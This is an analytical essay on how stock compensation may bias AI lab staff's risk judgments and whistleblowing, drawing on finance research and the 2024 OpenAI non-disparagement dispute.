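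A manager's home purchases are a good test of what she believes about house prices because she bears any loss herself. Suppose she thinks prices are equally likely to fall by 30% or rise by 10%. If she sells a mortgage bond, the buyer takes the risk and she keeps her bonus. If she buys a second home for $1 million, she expects to lose $100,000, and nothing in her job rewards her for buying it. Cheng and colleagues consider home purchases better evidence of belief than trades in an employer's shares, which can reflect loyalty. They focused on second homes and moves to more expensive homes, since people often buy a first home because they have reached the age for it.

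The managers increased their exposure to housing between 2004 and 2006, mostly through second homes and more expensive homes, and didn't sell before the crash. The increase was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Over the decade, their housing decisions did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups.

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy". One reason for doubt is that a pessimist might still buy a large house because it is pleasant to live in and shows off the owner's success. Cheng and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. Managers who expected a crash should also have expected their bonuses to end, and so should have bought cheaper homes relative to their current income. The study found little sign of this, although the income data were noisy.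 The managers also sold many of the homes in 2007–2009, which suggests that they had expected the good years to last. Some may have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show, but such bets were difficult and expensive.

The managers weren't subprime borrowers themselves, so the study is about house prices in general. A trader could have known that a particular bond was of very poor quality and still expected prices across the country to keep rising. Similarly, an evaluator at an AI lab could know about serious flaws in a model and sincerely think a catastrophe very unlikely.

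The home purchases are good evidence against widespread, knowing fraud about the housing market, but not against motivated belief, because a manager who had talked herself into optimism would have bought the same house. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that bad incentives can distort beliefs and that their tests can't identify why the managers missed the danger. Managers who worked on the selling side, and those at firms whose shares performed poorly in the crisis, did particularly badly on their own homes. Their jobs may have made them optimistic, or they may have already been optimistic when they took those jobs.

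No trade available to lab employees would be as revealing. A researcher who expects AI to kill her can't protect herself by selling her shares, and she wouldn't live to experience a loss from keeping them. Staff sales after Anthropic's lock-up ends may indicate something about what employees expect of the share price, but they will be hard to interpret because anyone with most of her wealth in one company has good reason to sell some of it.

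### Bank chief executives who kept their shares

Mid-level managers may have missed the danger, but their superiors do not seem to have seen it either. The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that bank chief executives with large stakes in their own banks generally held on to them and lost heavily in 2008. These executives could have saved a great deal of money by selling if they had seen the crisis coming.

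This counts against the view that a large stake makes people careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued for ownership on the grounds that owners look after their assets, and these executives had strong financial reasons to keep their banks solvent. But a stake makes people careful only about dangers they believe in, and taxpayers bore some of the 2008 losses instead of shareholders. The executives had also received years of cash pay that the crash didn't reduce, which is one reason regulators later made banks defer part of their bonuses.

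Founders are the people at AI labs most like these executives. An Anthropic co-founder would lose most of her fortune if the company caused a disaster, but that gives outsiders little reassurance unless she also judges the risk correctly. The comparison is weaker for an ordinary researcher, whose own caution can rarely determine whether the company survives.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

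Financial advisers who earn commissions have a reason to recommend expensive funds. If they did so cynically, they would invest their own savings somewhere cheaper. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, using the accounts of Canadian advisers and their clients. The investment-research site CXO Advisory reports that a 2017 draft covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large fund dealers between 1999 and 2013.

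The average adviser held only 1.2% of their own portfolio in passive funds, which are low-fee funds that track the market, and the average client held 1.5%. Like their clients, advisers traded often, bought what had recently gone up and diversified too little. After fees, both groups trailed market benchmarks by about 3% a year.

Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers kept investing in the same way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to reassure by holding bad funds themselves. Most of them apparently believed their own advice. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the study, found some dishonesty, since advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, but it attributed most of the differences in advisers' earnings to differences in their beliefs.

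An adviser's sincere mistakes can do a lot of damage because they can affect many clients. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) reports that an adviser's own portfolio is a good predictor of a client's, even after adjusting for the client's characteristics. Advisers in the sample had about 150 clients each. A rule against knowingly bad advice wouldn't stop an adviser who believes her advice is good. Legislators who rely on a few experts from the AI labs could likewise be misled by sincere mistakes.

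The advisers sincerely believed in expensive funds, but it isn't clear why. People who already liked these funds may have been more willing to sell them. Alternatively, years of earning commissions may have led advisers to like the funds, and they kept that belief after the commissions stopped, as the Israeli voters kept their new opinions after they no longer held their shares. Neither explanation requires a large fortune. The advisers are ordinary professionals whose advice directly affects their income, so in that respect they resemble a release evaluator more than an engineer with no say in releases.

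### Optimism at Google

The housing and adviser studies show what people believed, but not whether money changed their beliefs. Google's internal records offer better evidence of that, and are the closest anyone has come to measuring how share prices affect optimism among technology staff. Google's share price moves every day in ways that employees can't predict, so researchers can check whether employees' forecasts move with it.

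From April 2005 to September 2007, Google let all its employees bet play money on questions such as whether a product would launch by the end of the quarter. A contract paid 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a price of 0.70 implied a 70% chance. Winnings turned into raffle tickets for prizes worth about $10,000 a quarter. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studies 270 of these markets, in which 1,465 people traded. It compares prices with actual outcomes in the 157 markets where it was possible to tell which outcome was good for Google.

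| Subject | Markets | Overpricing of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All with a clear good outcome | 157 | 10 points |
| Projects finished on time | 38 | 24 points |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points (could be chance) |
| Demand for products | 51 | 4 points (could be chance) |
| Events outside Google | 42 | −11 points |

If a project had a 60% chance of meeting its deadline, the market's estimate would have been roughly 84%. But employees were too pessimistic about events outside the company.

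Employees who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on the good outcome, and they earned lower returns. Employees may have bet on their own deadlines to impress their managers, but that doesn't explain why the bias varied with the share price. The day after Google's shares rose by 2%, about one standard deviation, contracts on good outcomes were priced 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual. A rise two days earlier made no difference.

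Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the link between the rise in the shares and the optimism to company-wide mood swings rather than good news. They measured prices against the eventual results, so news that actually made success more likely wouldn't count as bias. News would also still matter two days later.

If shareholding causes the mood swings, people with more shares should react more strongly. *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, found that they did in a job-satisfaction survey that Google ran in September 2006. Employees with larger grants were more sensitive to the company's share price, but not to the stock market in general, and they didn't score as more emotionally volatile on a personality test. Google hadn't assigned grants at random, so people with large grants might still have differed in some other way. The effect was also tiny. For an employee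 with an average grant, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share price increased satisfaction by about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

Employees gave lower scores to job candidates and to colleagues' ideas on days when the shares rose, even though they were in a better mood. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share price on the day of an engineering interview lowered the candidate's chance of passing that round by about 0.8 percentage points. If AI labs are similar, an evaluator might become more confident about the company's deadlines after its shares rise, but also judge the model she is testing more harshly.

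Anthropic's shares have moved much more than Google's did, falling 9% between their first and second closes. If the effect on forecasts grew in proportion, prices for good outcomes would have dropped by around 14 to 18 points, though nobody has tested the effect on swings that large. A lab could largely avoid the problem by asking for important risk estimates on several different days.

Such a precaution wouldn't remove any constant bias from owning shares. That bias can't be measured from Google's data because nearly all of its employees always held some equity, leaving no comparable group without it. Koch Industries, a privately owned materials company in the same study, had almost no optimism bias in its markets. But Koch's employees bet on outside events such as commodity prices, and Google's employees weren't over-optimistic about outside events either.

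Google's employees also learned from their mistakes. More experienced traders bet against the biases, and by the end of the period the optimism had essentially disappeared. But Google's traders found out each quarter whether they had been right, while a researcher who forecasts a catastrophe within ten years gets no such feedback. New hires at Google were among the most optimistic, which could be a concern at Anthropic, where most of the staff are recent hires.

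Colleagues also seem to have influenced how people traded. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier analysis of Google's markets, found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. Seating has nothing to do with the size of a shareholding, so equity is unlikely to explain the similarity.

Some managers don't want such forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. They suggest several possible motives, including a wish to avoid being measured and a fear of creating inside information. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, an internal market on whether a model will pass its safety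 tests could raise the same legal problem by creating inside information.

### Executives' options and product recalls

Employees' optimism matters less if they can't act on it. Chief executives have the power to act, and researchers have studied whether their pay affects what their companies do. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) compared chief executives' stock options with their companies' product recalls. According to a New York Times summary quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen, the study covered two industries closely supervised by the US Food and Drug Administration and measured options as a share of the executive's total pay, averaged over two years.

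Wowak and colleagues found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were later more likely to have a product recall, and had more recalls. This fits the earlier example of options that reward risk. The link was weaker when the chief executive had founded the company or had long held the job.

The recalls came after the pay, so they can't have caused it. But boards often grant options to encourage a cautious executive to take more risks. A board that had already decided on a risky line of products might grant more options, and those products could then lead to recalls regardless of the executive's pay. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a careful company may recall a product that a less careful one would leave on sale.

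The study covered options but not restricted stock, so it is less informative about Anthropic, where most employee options behave like shares and the chief executive is a founder. It is more relevant to a lab that hires a chief executive from outside and grants new options at the current share price. A researcher with the same options would have the same reason to favor risk. She usually can't order a release, but the options could still affect whether she reports a problem.

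### Decisions around vesting dates

Vesting dates allow a better test of cause and effect. An executive can usually sell shares soon after they vest, so she has the most reason to care about the current share price then. A company normally sets these dates years in advance, before it knows what opportunities it will have in a particular quarter. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) used this timing to study American chief executives over 26,724 company-quarters from 2006 to 2010.

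When more of a chief executive's equity vested in a quarter, the company's investment grew more slowly. An increase in vesting equity of one standard deviation was associated with a reduction in investment growth equal to 0.2% of the company's assets a year. This was 11% of average investment, or about $1.8 million for the median company. The executive also sold about $140,000 more stock. Part of the reduction was in research and development spending, which lowers profits immediately but may not pay off for years.

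Reverse causation is still possible. If shares vest only when profits reach a target, cutting investment could trigger the vesting. Edmans and colleagues got similar results after removing grants that depended on performance. Boards might also have timed vesting for quarters in which they expected few good projects. Boards are less likely to predict this years ahead, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only grants at least two years old and still found the effect.

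It is harder to tell whether the cuts did any harm. Edmans and colleagues found no change in operating costs relative to sales. If chief executives who usually spend too much were becoming more disciplined when their shares were about to vest, they would presumably have reduced those costs too. The study also found that companies were more likely to issue positive profit forecasts in quarters when more equity vested, and that executives' share sales were concentrated just after those forecasts.

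Executives also seem to time other news. Edmans and colleagues cite a companion study in which Edmans and three other economists found that chief executives moved news into the months when their equity vested and out of the months just before and after. A lab's management could similarly announce a new model shortly before a date when insiders can sell, or hold back a worrying safety result until after that date. No study has yet checked whether any lab does this.

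The executives in this sample raised short-term profits by cutting research, so the investment result doesn't necessarily predict faster AI development at a frontier lab. A lab whose share price depends on growth might instead rush out a product and cut research that won't make money soon, which could include safety research. A large unsold stake should limit this, because an executive who damages the company also lowers the value of her remaining shares. In the sample, the average unvested holding was $5.7 million, compared with $785,000 vesting in an average quarter.

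An ordinary researcher doesn't set the budget or the date of an announcement, so she has few ways to raise the share price before she sells. She may still have more money at stake than the chief executives in the study. After Anthropic reports its 2026 results, an employee with the median holding of about $10 million will be able to sell stock worth another $3.5 million at the offer price, if enough of it has vested. That is more than four times what vested for the average chief executive in a quarter. Thousands of her colleagues will be able to sell at the same time, so a proposal to delay a release could face much more opposition in the preceding weeks than at other times of the year.

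## Whether share wealth makes employees stay, leave or speak

An employee who thinks her lab is about to release a dangerous model can argue against the release inside the company, resign, or warn people outside. Equity could make the last two choices harder or easier. The golden-handcuffs view is that unvested shares keep her in the job and quiet, while the independence view is that money from shares she has already sold frees her to leave or speak.

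Both views predict more resignations after vesting dates and chances to sell, so a rise at those times doesn't show which is right. The total number of departures is a better test. If unvested shares only postpone resignations, the extra departures after a vesting date should roughly equal the number missing before it. If wealth frees people to leave, the total should rise, because some employees will leave who would otherwise have stayed.

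### Resignations before and after vesting

*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied turnover at companies that had made a large grant of options to ordinary employees, typically vesting after three years. While the options were vesting, the number of employees leaving each year fell by about 2% of the workforce. A company of 1,000 people that normally loses 200 a year would lose 180 instead. If half the staff held options and only they responded, their departures would fall from 100 to 80.

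Turnover then rose in the fourth year, which reversed 87% of the reduction, so the options mostly delayed departures. In the example, 60 people who would have left in the first three years stay, and 52 extra people leave in the fourth. The true reversal may be larger, because some companies made a second large grant that kept people for longer.

After companies granted options, turnover fell only if the stock market had done well since the grant. This suggests that the options kept people, rather than any improvements in working conditions that companies may have made at the same time. Better conditions would presumably keep people in a falling market too, when options are worth little. A rising market also tends to bring more job offers from other companies, which makes the fall in departures more striking.

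*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) tracks individual employees around the dates their options vested. Shortly after vesting, option holders quit at a rate 88% to 239% higher than expected. If 1% normally quit each month, about 1.9% to 3.4% would quit in a month just after vesting. The increase appeared only in voluntary resignations, and it was larger when employees' unexercised options were worth more. The paper estimates that the options delayed departures by three to five months. At a lab that releases a new model every few months, a researcher who delays resigning that long may still work there when it releases the model she objected to.

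Both studies support the golden-handcuffs view. They are weaker evidence against the independence view, since options at an ordinary company rarely pay enough to live on for years.

### What one employee gives up by leaving

Suppose a researcher named Omar joins a private lab on 1 February 2025 and receives 48,000 shares, which vest over four years with a one-year cliff. The lab lists in November 2026 and reports its annual results the following February. It uses Anthropic's reported staff terms, so Omar can sell 10% of his shares at the listing and another 35% after the results. The table assumes that those percentages apply to his whole grant and that a share is always worth $80.

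| Omar leaves on | Vested | Forfeited | Could have sold by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | $0 | $3.84m | $0 |
| 2 February 2026 | $0.96m | $2.88m | $0 |
| 20 November 2026 | $1.68m | $2.16m | $0.38m |
| 2 March 2027 | $2.00m | $1.84m | $1.73m |

Omar keeps an extra $960,000 if he waits two days at the end of January 2026. The financial incentive to stay is strongest just before a vesting date like this, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before one. Between November and March, the amount Omar would forfeit by leaving falls by only $320,000, but the cash he could have raised grows by about $1.35 million. If many people in his position left in March, financial independence would explain it better than vesting.

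A lab can change this by shortening or abolishing the cliff. If Omar's shares had vested monthly from the start, he could have left on 31 January 2026 with 11,000 of them, worth $880,000. A lab might make the change simply to attract recruits, but new staff would also forfeit less money if they resigned in protest. That could matter at Anthropic, which has many recent hires.

New grants give employees a reason to stay. Suppose a lab gives an employee 12,000 shares every year, with each grant vesting evenly over four years. After a few years, she always has between 18,000 and 30,000 unvested shares, so whenever she leaves, she forfeits $1.4 million to $2.4 million at $80 a share.

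### Departures after a listing

Companies often list just after a breakthrough, so comparing one company before and after its listing could be misleading. Bernstein (2011), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, instead compared technology companies that completed their listing with ones that filed to list but then withdrew. Withdrawal depended partly on luck, since companies that filed just before an unusually bad two months for the Nasdaq index were about 11 percentage points less likely to complete their listing.

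If inventors at these unlucky companies were one percentage point less likely to leave, and only 11 in every 100 companies had withdrawn their plans to list because of the market, then listing would have raised the departure rate at those 11 by about nine percentage points. This estimate holds only if two bad months on the Nasdaq don't affect inventors' careers in some other way over the next five years. Bernstein argues that they don't, since companies that filed in the same year faced much the same job market.

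Using this method, Bernstein found that inventors were 18% more likely to leave after a listing. At the companies that listed, the inventors who left had produced patents that were cited more often than those of the inventors who stayed.

Management seems to explain the departures better than sudden wealth does, although Bernstein had no data on pay and couldn't test the effect of wealth directly. Inventors were more likely to leave after a listing when the chief executive didn't also chair the board, and so was presumably more exposed to pressure from investors. Where the chief executive was also chairman, departures did not rise significantly, although a listing should have made inventors just as rich there. Google's prospectus did warn that many senior staff had fully vested their first option grants and might lack a financial reason to stay.

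Bernstein's data also omit the people most relevant to the independence view. The study tracks inventors through their patents, so it can follow someone who moves to another company and patents again, but not an engineer who retires on her shares or joins a campaign group.

*Going Entrepreneurial?* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2017) applied the same Nasdaq method to American employment records covering about 800 high-tech companies. On average, 4.7% of employees left for a start-up within three years of the filing. For companies that completed their listing, the estimate was 17.5%. Moves to established companies didn't increase.

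To test whether wealth was the reason, they examined companies in industries whose shares had risen over the previous two years, where earlier stock grants would have been worth more. The listing had a larger effect at these companies, but only on men. They also used the chief executive's exit as a rough measure of cultural change and found no sign that it explained the departures.

A later version, *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (2020), counts only departures to key positions at start-ups, and finds that a listing raised the rate of these departures by more than five percentage points. Here Babina and colleagues attribute the departures to managers becoming less willing to experiment once a company is public. Both versions find that listings make people leave for start-ups, but there is still little evidence that money is the reason.

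Such departures don't necessarily slow AI development, because a researcher with $10 million in the bank can afford to start another lab as easily as a safety organisation.

On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the same question about its staff. A few weeks of resignations were too little evidence to answer it, because Babina and colleagues followed departures for three years and Bernstein for five, and because most of Anthropic's staff still couldn't sell most of their shares in early December.

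### Waiting for a chance to sell

An employee of a private lab who wants to sell shares before speaking out has to wait for a tender offer. OpenAI's share sales have come every seven or eight months on average. Anthropic's staff waited most of a year between the buyback of May 2025 and the sale in early 2026, then about as long again for the listing.

The company also decides who may take part in a share sale. If only current staff can sell, vested shares, like unvested ones, give employees a reason to stay. If Omar's lab had stayed private and set that rule, resigning in November 2026 would have cost him $2.16 million in unvested shares and left him with another $1.68 million in vested shares that he couldn't turn into cash. OpenAI let former employees sell in its October 2025 sale, but the threat of exclusion from tender offers had been part of its 2024 dispute with departing staff. A minimum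 period of service would exclude recent hires, who have had the least time to save.

A lock-up gives Omar much less reason to stay than unvested shares would, since he keeps his vested shares if he resigns. But he can't sell them until the lock-up ends, even if he resigns, so he would still lose money if public criticism lowered the share price. A lock-up is therefore more likely to delay public criticism than resignations.

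Before the listing, Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The staged lock-up it adopted lets employees sell some shares early but keeps them exposed to the share price for longer. If holding shares does discourage staff from speaking out, criticism should increase gradually during 2027 as shares are released, rather than jump on a single date.

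Employees who can sell their shares may choose to keep them. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that brokers found almost nobody willing to sell Anthropic shares in July 2026, when private trades implied a value of $1.2 trillion for the company. This is only rough evidence of whether employees wanted to sell, because the shortage of sellers included early investors as well as staff, and private companies commonly restrict sales they haven't arranged.

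An employee who sold $1 million of shares in the early 2026 sale, at a valuation of $350 billion, gave up roughly $3 million in further gains by the listing, or somewhat less after allowing for new shares issued in between. Gains that large make selling for the sake of independence look expensive. The most optimistic employees are presumably the least likely to sell, so the people who stay most exposed to the share price may be those who already worried least about the company's direction.

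### Stock options and silence about fraud

The best-known evidence that equity keeps employees quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined companies whose shareholders had sued them for misreporting their finances. The sample had 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. The comparison group was all the other companies in a large database of executive pay, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

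While the misreporting lasted, the misreporting companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the other companies, according to a summary by Posner (2016), a lawyer at Cooley. The misreporting companies' average was 2.17% before the misreporting began and 1.67% after it became public.

Among the misreporting companies, those without a whistleblower had granted more options.

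| Options as a share of all company stock | Employee blew the whistle | No employee did |
|---|---|---|
| Granted during the misreporting | 1.37% | 2.44% |
| Held by employees | 3.47% | 6.14% |

Rajgopal told the Wall Street Journal that "companies compensate you for not speaking up", but the figures can't show that managers granted the options for this purpose. Giving options to the whole workforce would be a very expensive way to silence a few accountants. Companies with inflated share prices may also have granted more options because employees were keen to have them. And a large, mature company probably grants a smaller percentage of its stock and has more employees who might report something, which could by itself produce the difference in the table.

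Call and colleagues compared each company's grants with its own grants in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. This comparison can't account for other things that changed at the same time as the fraud. They call their evidence circumstantial, and Sloan (2016) goes further in a published discussion of the study, finding the evidence puzzling in several respects and asking for more research on employees' motives.

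If options do keep employees quiet, the effect could be strong at a frontier lab. Anthropic's 1.8 billion employee options equaled about 13% of its outstanding shares at the listing, over twice the level at the misreporting companies where nobody spoke up. But employees with options have an unusually clear reason to stay quiet about accounting fraud, because exposing it removes the false profits holding up the share price. A warning about a future AI danger may not affect the price.

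*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes an experiment comparing managers paid in restricted stock with managers paid in stock they could sell freely. Restricted stock made whistleblowing more likely when there was a large reward for it, but could discourage it when there wasn't.

In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson gave 211 people a scenario in which their options would vest either soon or much later, and were either profitable or worthless at the current share price. When vesting was near, people were more willing to report fraud if their options were profitable, the opposite of what the golden-handcuffs view predicts. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that these people wanted to stop the damage before it destroyed the value of their options.

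The paper also offers a less flattering explanation. Half of the participants who held stock options in real life said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, which would be insider trading. The paper is an unfinished draft and records only what people said they would do, but it raises a difficulty for the independence view. An employee of a listed lab who discovers a serious hidden danger may not be able to sell her shares legally until the public knows about it, so to speak without a stake in the share price, she would need to have sold them before she found out.

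### Money that doesn't depend on the employer

Unemployment insurance gives workers some income after they lose a job, whatever happens to their former employer's shares. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when these benefits rose sharply, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The authorities also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid.

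Factory managers don't set unemployment benefits, so a dangerous factory is unlikely to have caused the increase in benefits. Governments may raise benefits when many people fear for their jobs, and that fear could also affect how often they complain. But benefits should matter most to workers who risk being fired for complaining, and the effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

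This doesn't contradict Call and colleagues, because unemployment benefits and stock options affect different costs of speaking. Imagine three employees, each with $2 million. The first has it all in unvested shares, the second in vested shares she can't yet sell, and the third in cash. Each is considering a public warning that has a 50% chance of getting her dismissed and will lower the share price by 5%. Leaving aside lost salary, the warning would cost the first employee $1.05 million on average, the second $100,000 and the third nothing. Whether $2 million keeps an employee silent or helps her speak could therefore depend on how she holds it.

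Large savings may not make lab staff much more willing to speak, even though unemployment benefits are tiny by comparison. Those benefits remove the fear of being unable to pay the rent, which most senior AI researchers never had because another company would probably hire them quickly. Going from $1 million in savings to $5 million may make little further difference. The complaints in the study also went to a regulator that could impose penalties, whereas an AI researcher who doubts her employer's forecasts of catastrophe may have no comparable authority to approach.

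Rewards could offset what employees lose by speaking. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines an American law that pays people who expose fraud against the government. After appeals-court decisions increased the financial incentives, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a higher proportion of them. A separate programme for breaches of securities law pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, as Posner explains, and had made one award of over $30 million by 2016. An award of that size would matter even to an employee with Anthropic's average holding of $44 million. But she could qualify only if the company had broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about a danger, and most disagreements over whether a model is safe enough don't involve such a breach.

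### Giving the shares away

An employee who plans to give her money away may still have reason to protect it, because a fall in the share price would leave less for the causes she supports. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, which could bring philanthropy more than $100 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). At the offer price, the pledged shares were worth about $111 billion. If the shares fall by 5% before the founders sell or donate them, the causes they support lose about $5.6 billion, and the founders lose about $1.4 billion on the 20% they keep.

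Drake Thomas of Anthropic conceded that pledged money can bias donors too. They may be less suspicious of this motive than of greed because it is generous. If the money is for AI safety, they might tell themselves that a release they have doubts about will pay for the research that makes later ones safe.

Donation matching can also make it harder to leave. Suppose Omar has pledged half of his equity, and his lab adds three shares for each one he gives, as in the Anthropic scheme that Thomas described. If the lab matches only vested shares and Omar leaves in November 2026, he loses $1.08 million himself and his charities lose $4.32 million. He could feel that he has no right to resign, even if he would gladly give up his own $1.08 million.

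The charity's financial tie to the company ends when the charity or the donor sells the shares. If Omar gives $500,000 in cash to a safety organisation, a later fall in the share price doesn't change what it received. But if he has only promised it shares worth $500,000 today, the value of the gift still depends on how his employer does. An organisation that expects much of its budget to come from one lab's employees has a financial reason to be lenient towards that lab, even if it owns no stock in the company and has no contract with it.

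## The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's departure agreements

A shareholder may keep quiet about a danger because a warning could lower the share price. Until 2024, people who resigned from OpenAI had a stronger reason to keep quiet, because the company asked them to promise never to disparage it and warned that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. They also had to keep the agreement secret, so the practice became public only in May 2024, when the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

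### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI's staff held their profit participation units through a holding company, Aestas, LLC (2023). The units vested on the usual four-year schedule with a one-year cliff, and employees who left lost any unvested units. The holding company's agreement also cancelled all their vested units, backdated to the day they left, unless they signed a general release of claims within 60 days.

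Someone who signs a general release normally gives up the right to sue over past events. An employee who read the clause when she joined would have had little reason to expect anything more. But the release had to be in a form acceptable to the company, which in practice let the company write it. The agreement listed a few rights that the release couldn't take away, such as her right to certain payments the company already owed her, but the list didn't include the right to criticise OpenAI.

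The release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. It covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if made in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date. It made exceptions for rights that employees can't legally give up, but not for true criticism.

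Departing employees also had to keep the terms secret for life. They could tell their lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and immediate family, but they were liable if any of those people told anyone else. If OpenAI proved that an employee had broken the agreement, it could take back the employee's equity, claim damages and recover its legal fees. Most disputes would go to private arbitration instead of court.

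In return for all this, the leaver only kept the units she had already earned. When a company offers severance pay in exchange for silence, a departing employee can decline it and be no worse off. An OpenAI employee who declined to sign stood to lose her units.

They also had little time to decide. The holding company's agreement gave them 60 days, but the release became void if they didn't sign it within seven days. Vox obtained e-mails in which OpenAI refused one person's request for an extra week and told another, who had asked for two, that not signing "could impact your equity". Piper reports that most departing employees gave in.

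Many departing employees may have had nothing critical to say. Suppose one had $2 million in vested units and thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she refused to sign. Refusing would cost her $200,000 on average, while signing would have no immediate downside. She had to decide within seven days, though she might not know for years whether she would ever want to criticise the company.

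The agreement also raised the amount she could lose by speaking later. A warning that lowered the share price by 5% would normally cost her $100,000 of her $2 million. Under the release, it could cost her the full $2 million plus damages. Her promise would still bind her after she sold the shares, so OpenAI could still sue her for damages.

### Control over who could sell

OpenAI could make vested units nearly worthless to their owner without cancelling them. The Aestas agreement let the holding company's manager, an OpenAI company, decide who could sell units in each tender offer, how many, and at what price. The units had no other regular market, and owners needed the company's consent to transfer them. According to the agreement's cover, the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash without paying the owners anything. An owner whom OpenAI excluded from every tender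 offer could have waited indefinitely for any money.

OpenAI used exclusion from tender events as a threat at least once, and a promise never to cancel vested equity would not have protected against it. One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. According to Vox, the company then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that unless he signed he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

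The Aestas agreement also allowed the company to cancel the units of some people it removed as members of the holding company. Dismissal alone wasn't enough, although Vox described the power as covering any employee OpenAI dismissed. But one sufficient ground was a good-faith decision that someone's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, and a company could plausibly decide this about a prominent critic.

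Finally, the company could buy out a former employee at any time for the fair market value of her units. She would keep the gains she had already made but miss any later rise in value. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion when the dispute began and at $500 billion by October 2025.

### Who knew about the terms

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, resigned. After it came out, a spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources said this was a change of policy as they understood it.

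The next day Sam Altman apologised. He repeated that the company had never taken back vested equity and said the provision should never have been in its documents. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents Piper published with a second article on 22 May made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release to keep their vested units. The release carried the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement on 10 April 2023, and his signature appears three times on one page. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge, but the company didn't answer directly.

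The signatures show that OpenAI's most senior managers were responsible for the terms, even if they hadn't read them. Altman may not have read the clause, which is on the fifty-first page of a dense legal document, and chief executives sign many of those. The threats in the e-mails could have come from staff following a procedure. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov was working at Anthropic by then, so he presumably had a financial interest in a competitor.

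On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. A mutual provision also bars the company from criticising the former employee. In the comments on *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Piper wrote that this exception covered Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic. If she was right, some of the best-informed people in the industry were still barred from criticising OpenAI.

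### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit papers and expected to lose his vested equity as a result.

Kokotajlo said the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million. Units without a public price are hard to value, which may explain the difference. Kokotajlo also wrote that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. On the lower valuation, the family's other assets would have been worth no more than about $300,000.

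He told people online that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He had unusually strong reasons to value that freedom, because he thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Someone with those beliefs has less use for money in the distant future and more reason to want to warn people now.

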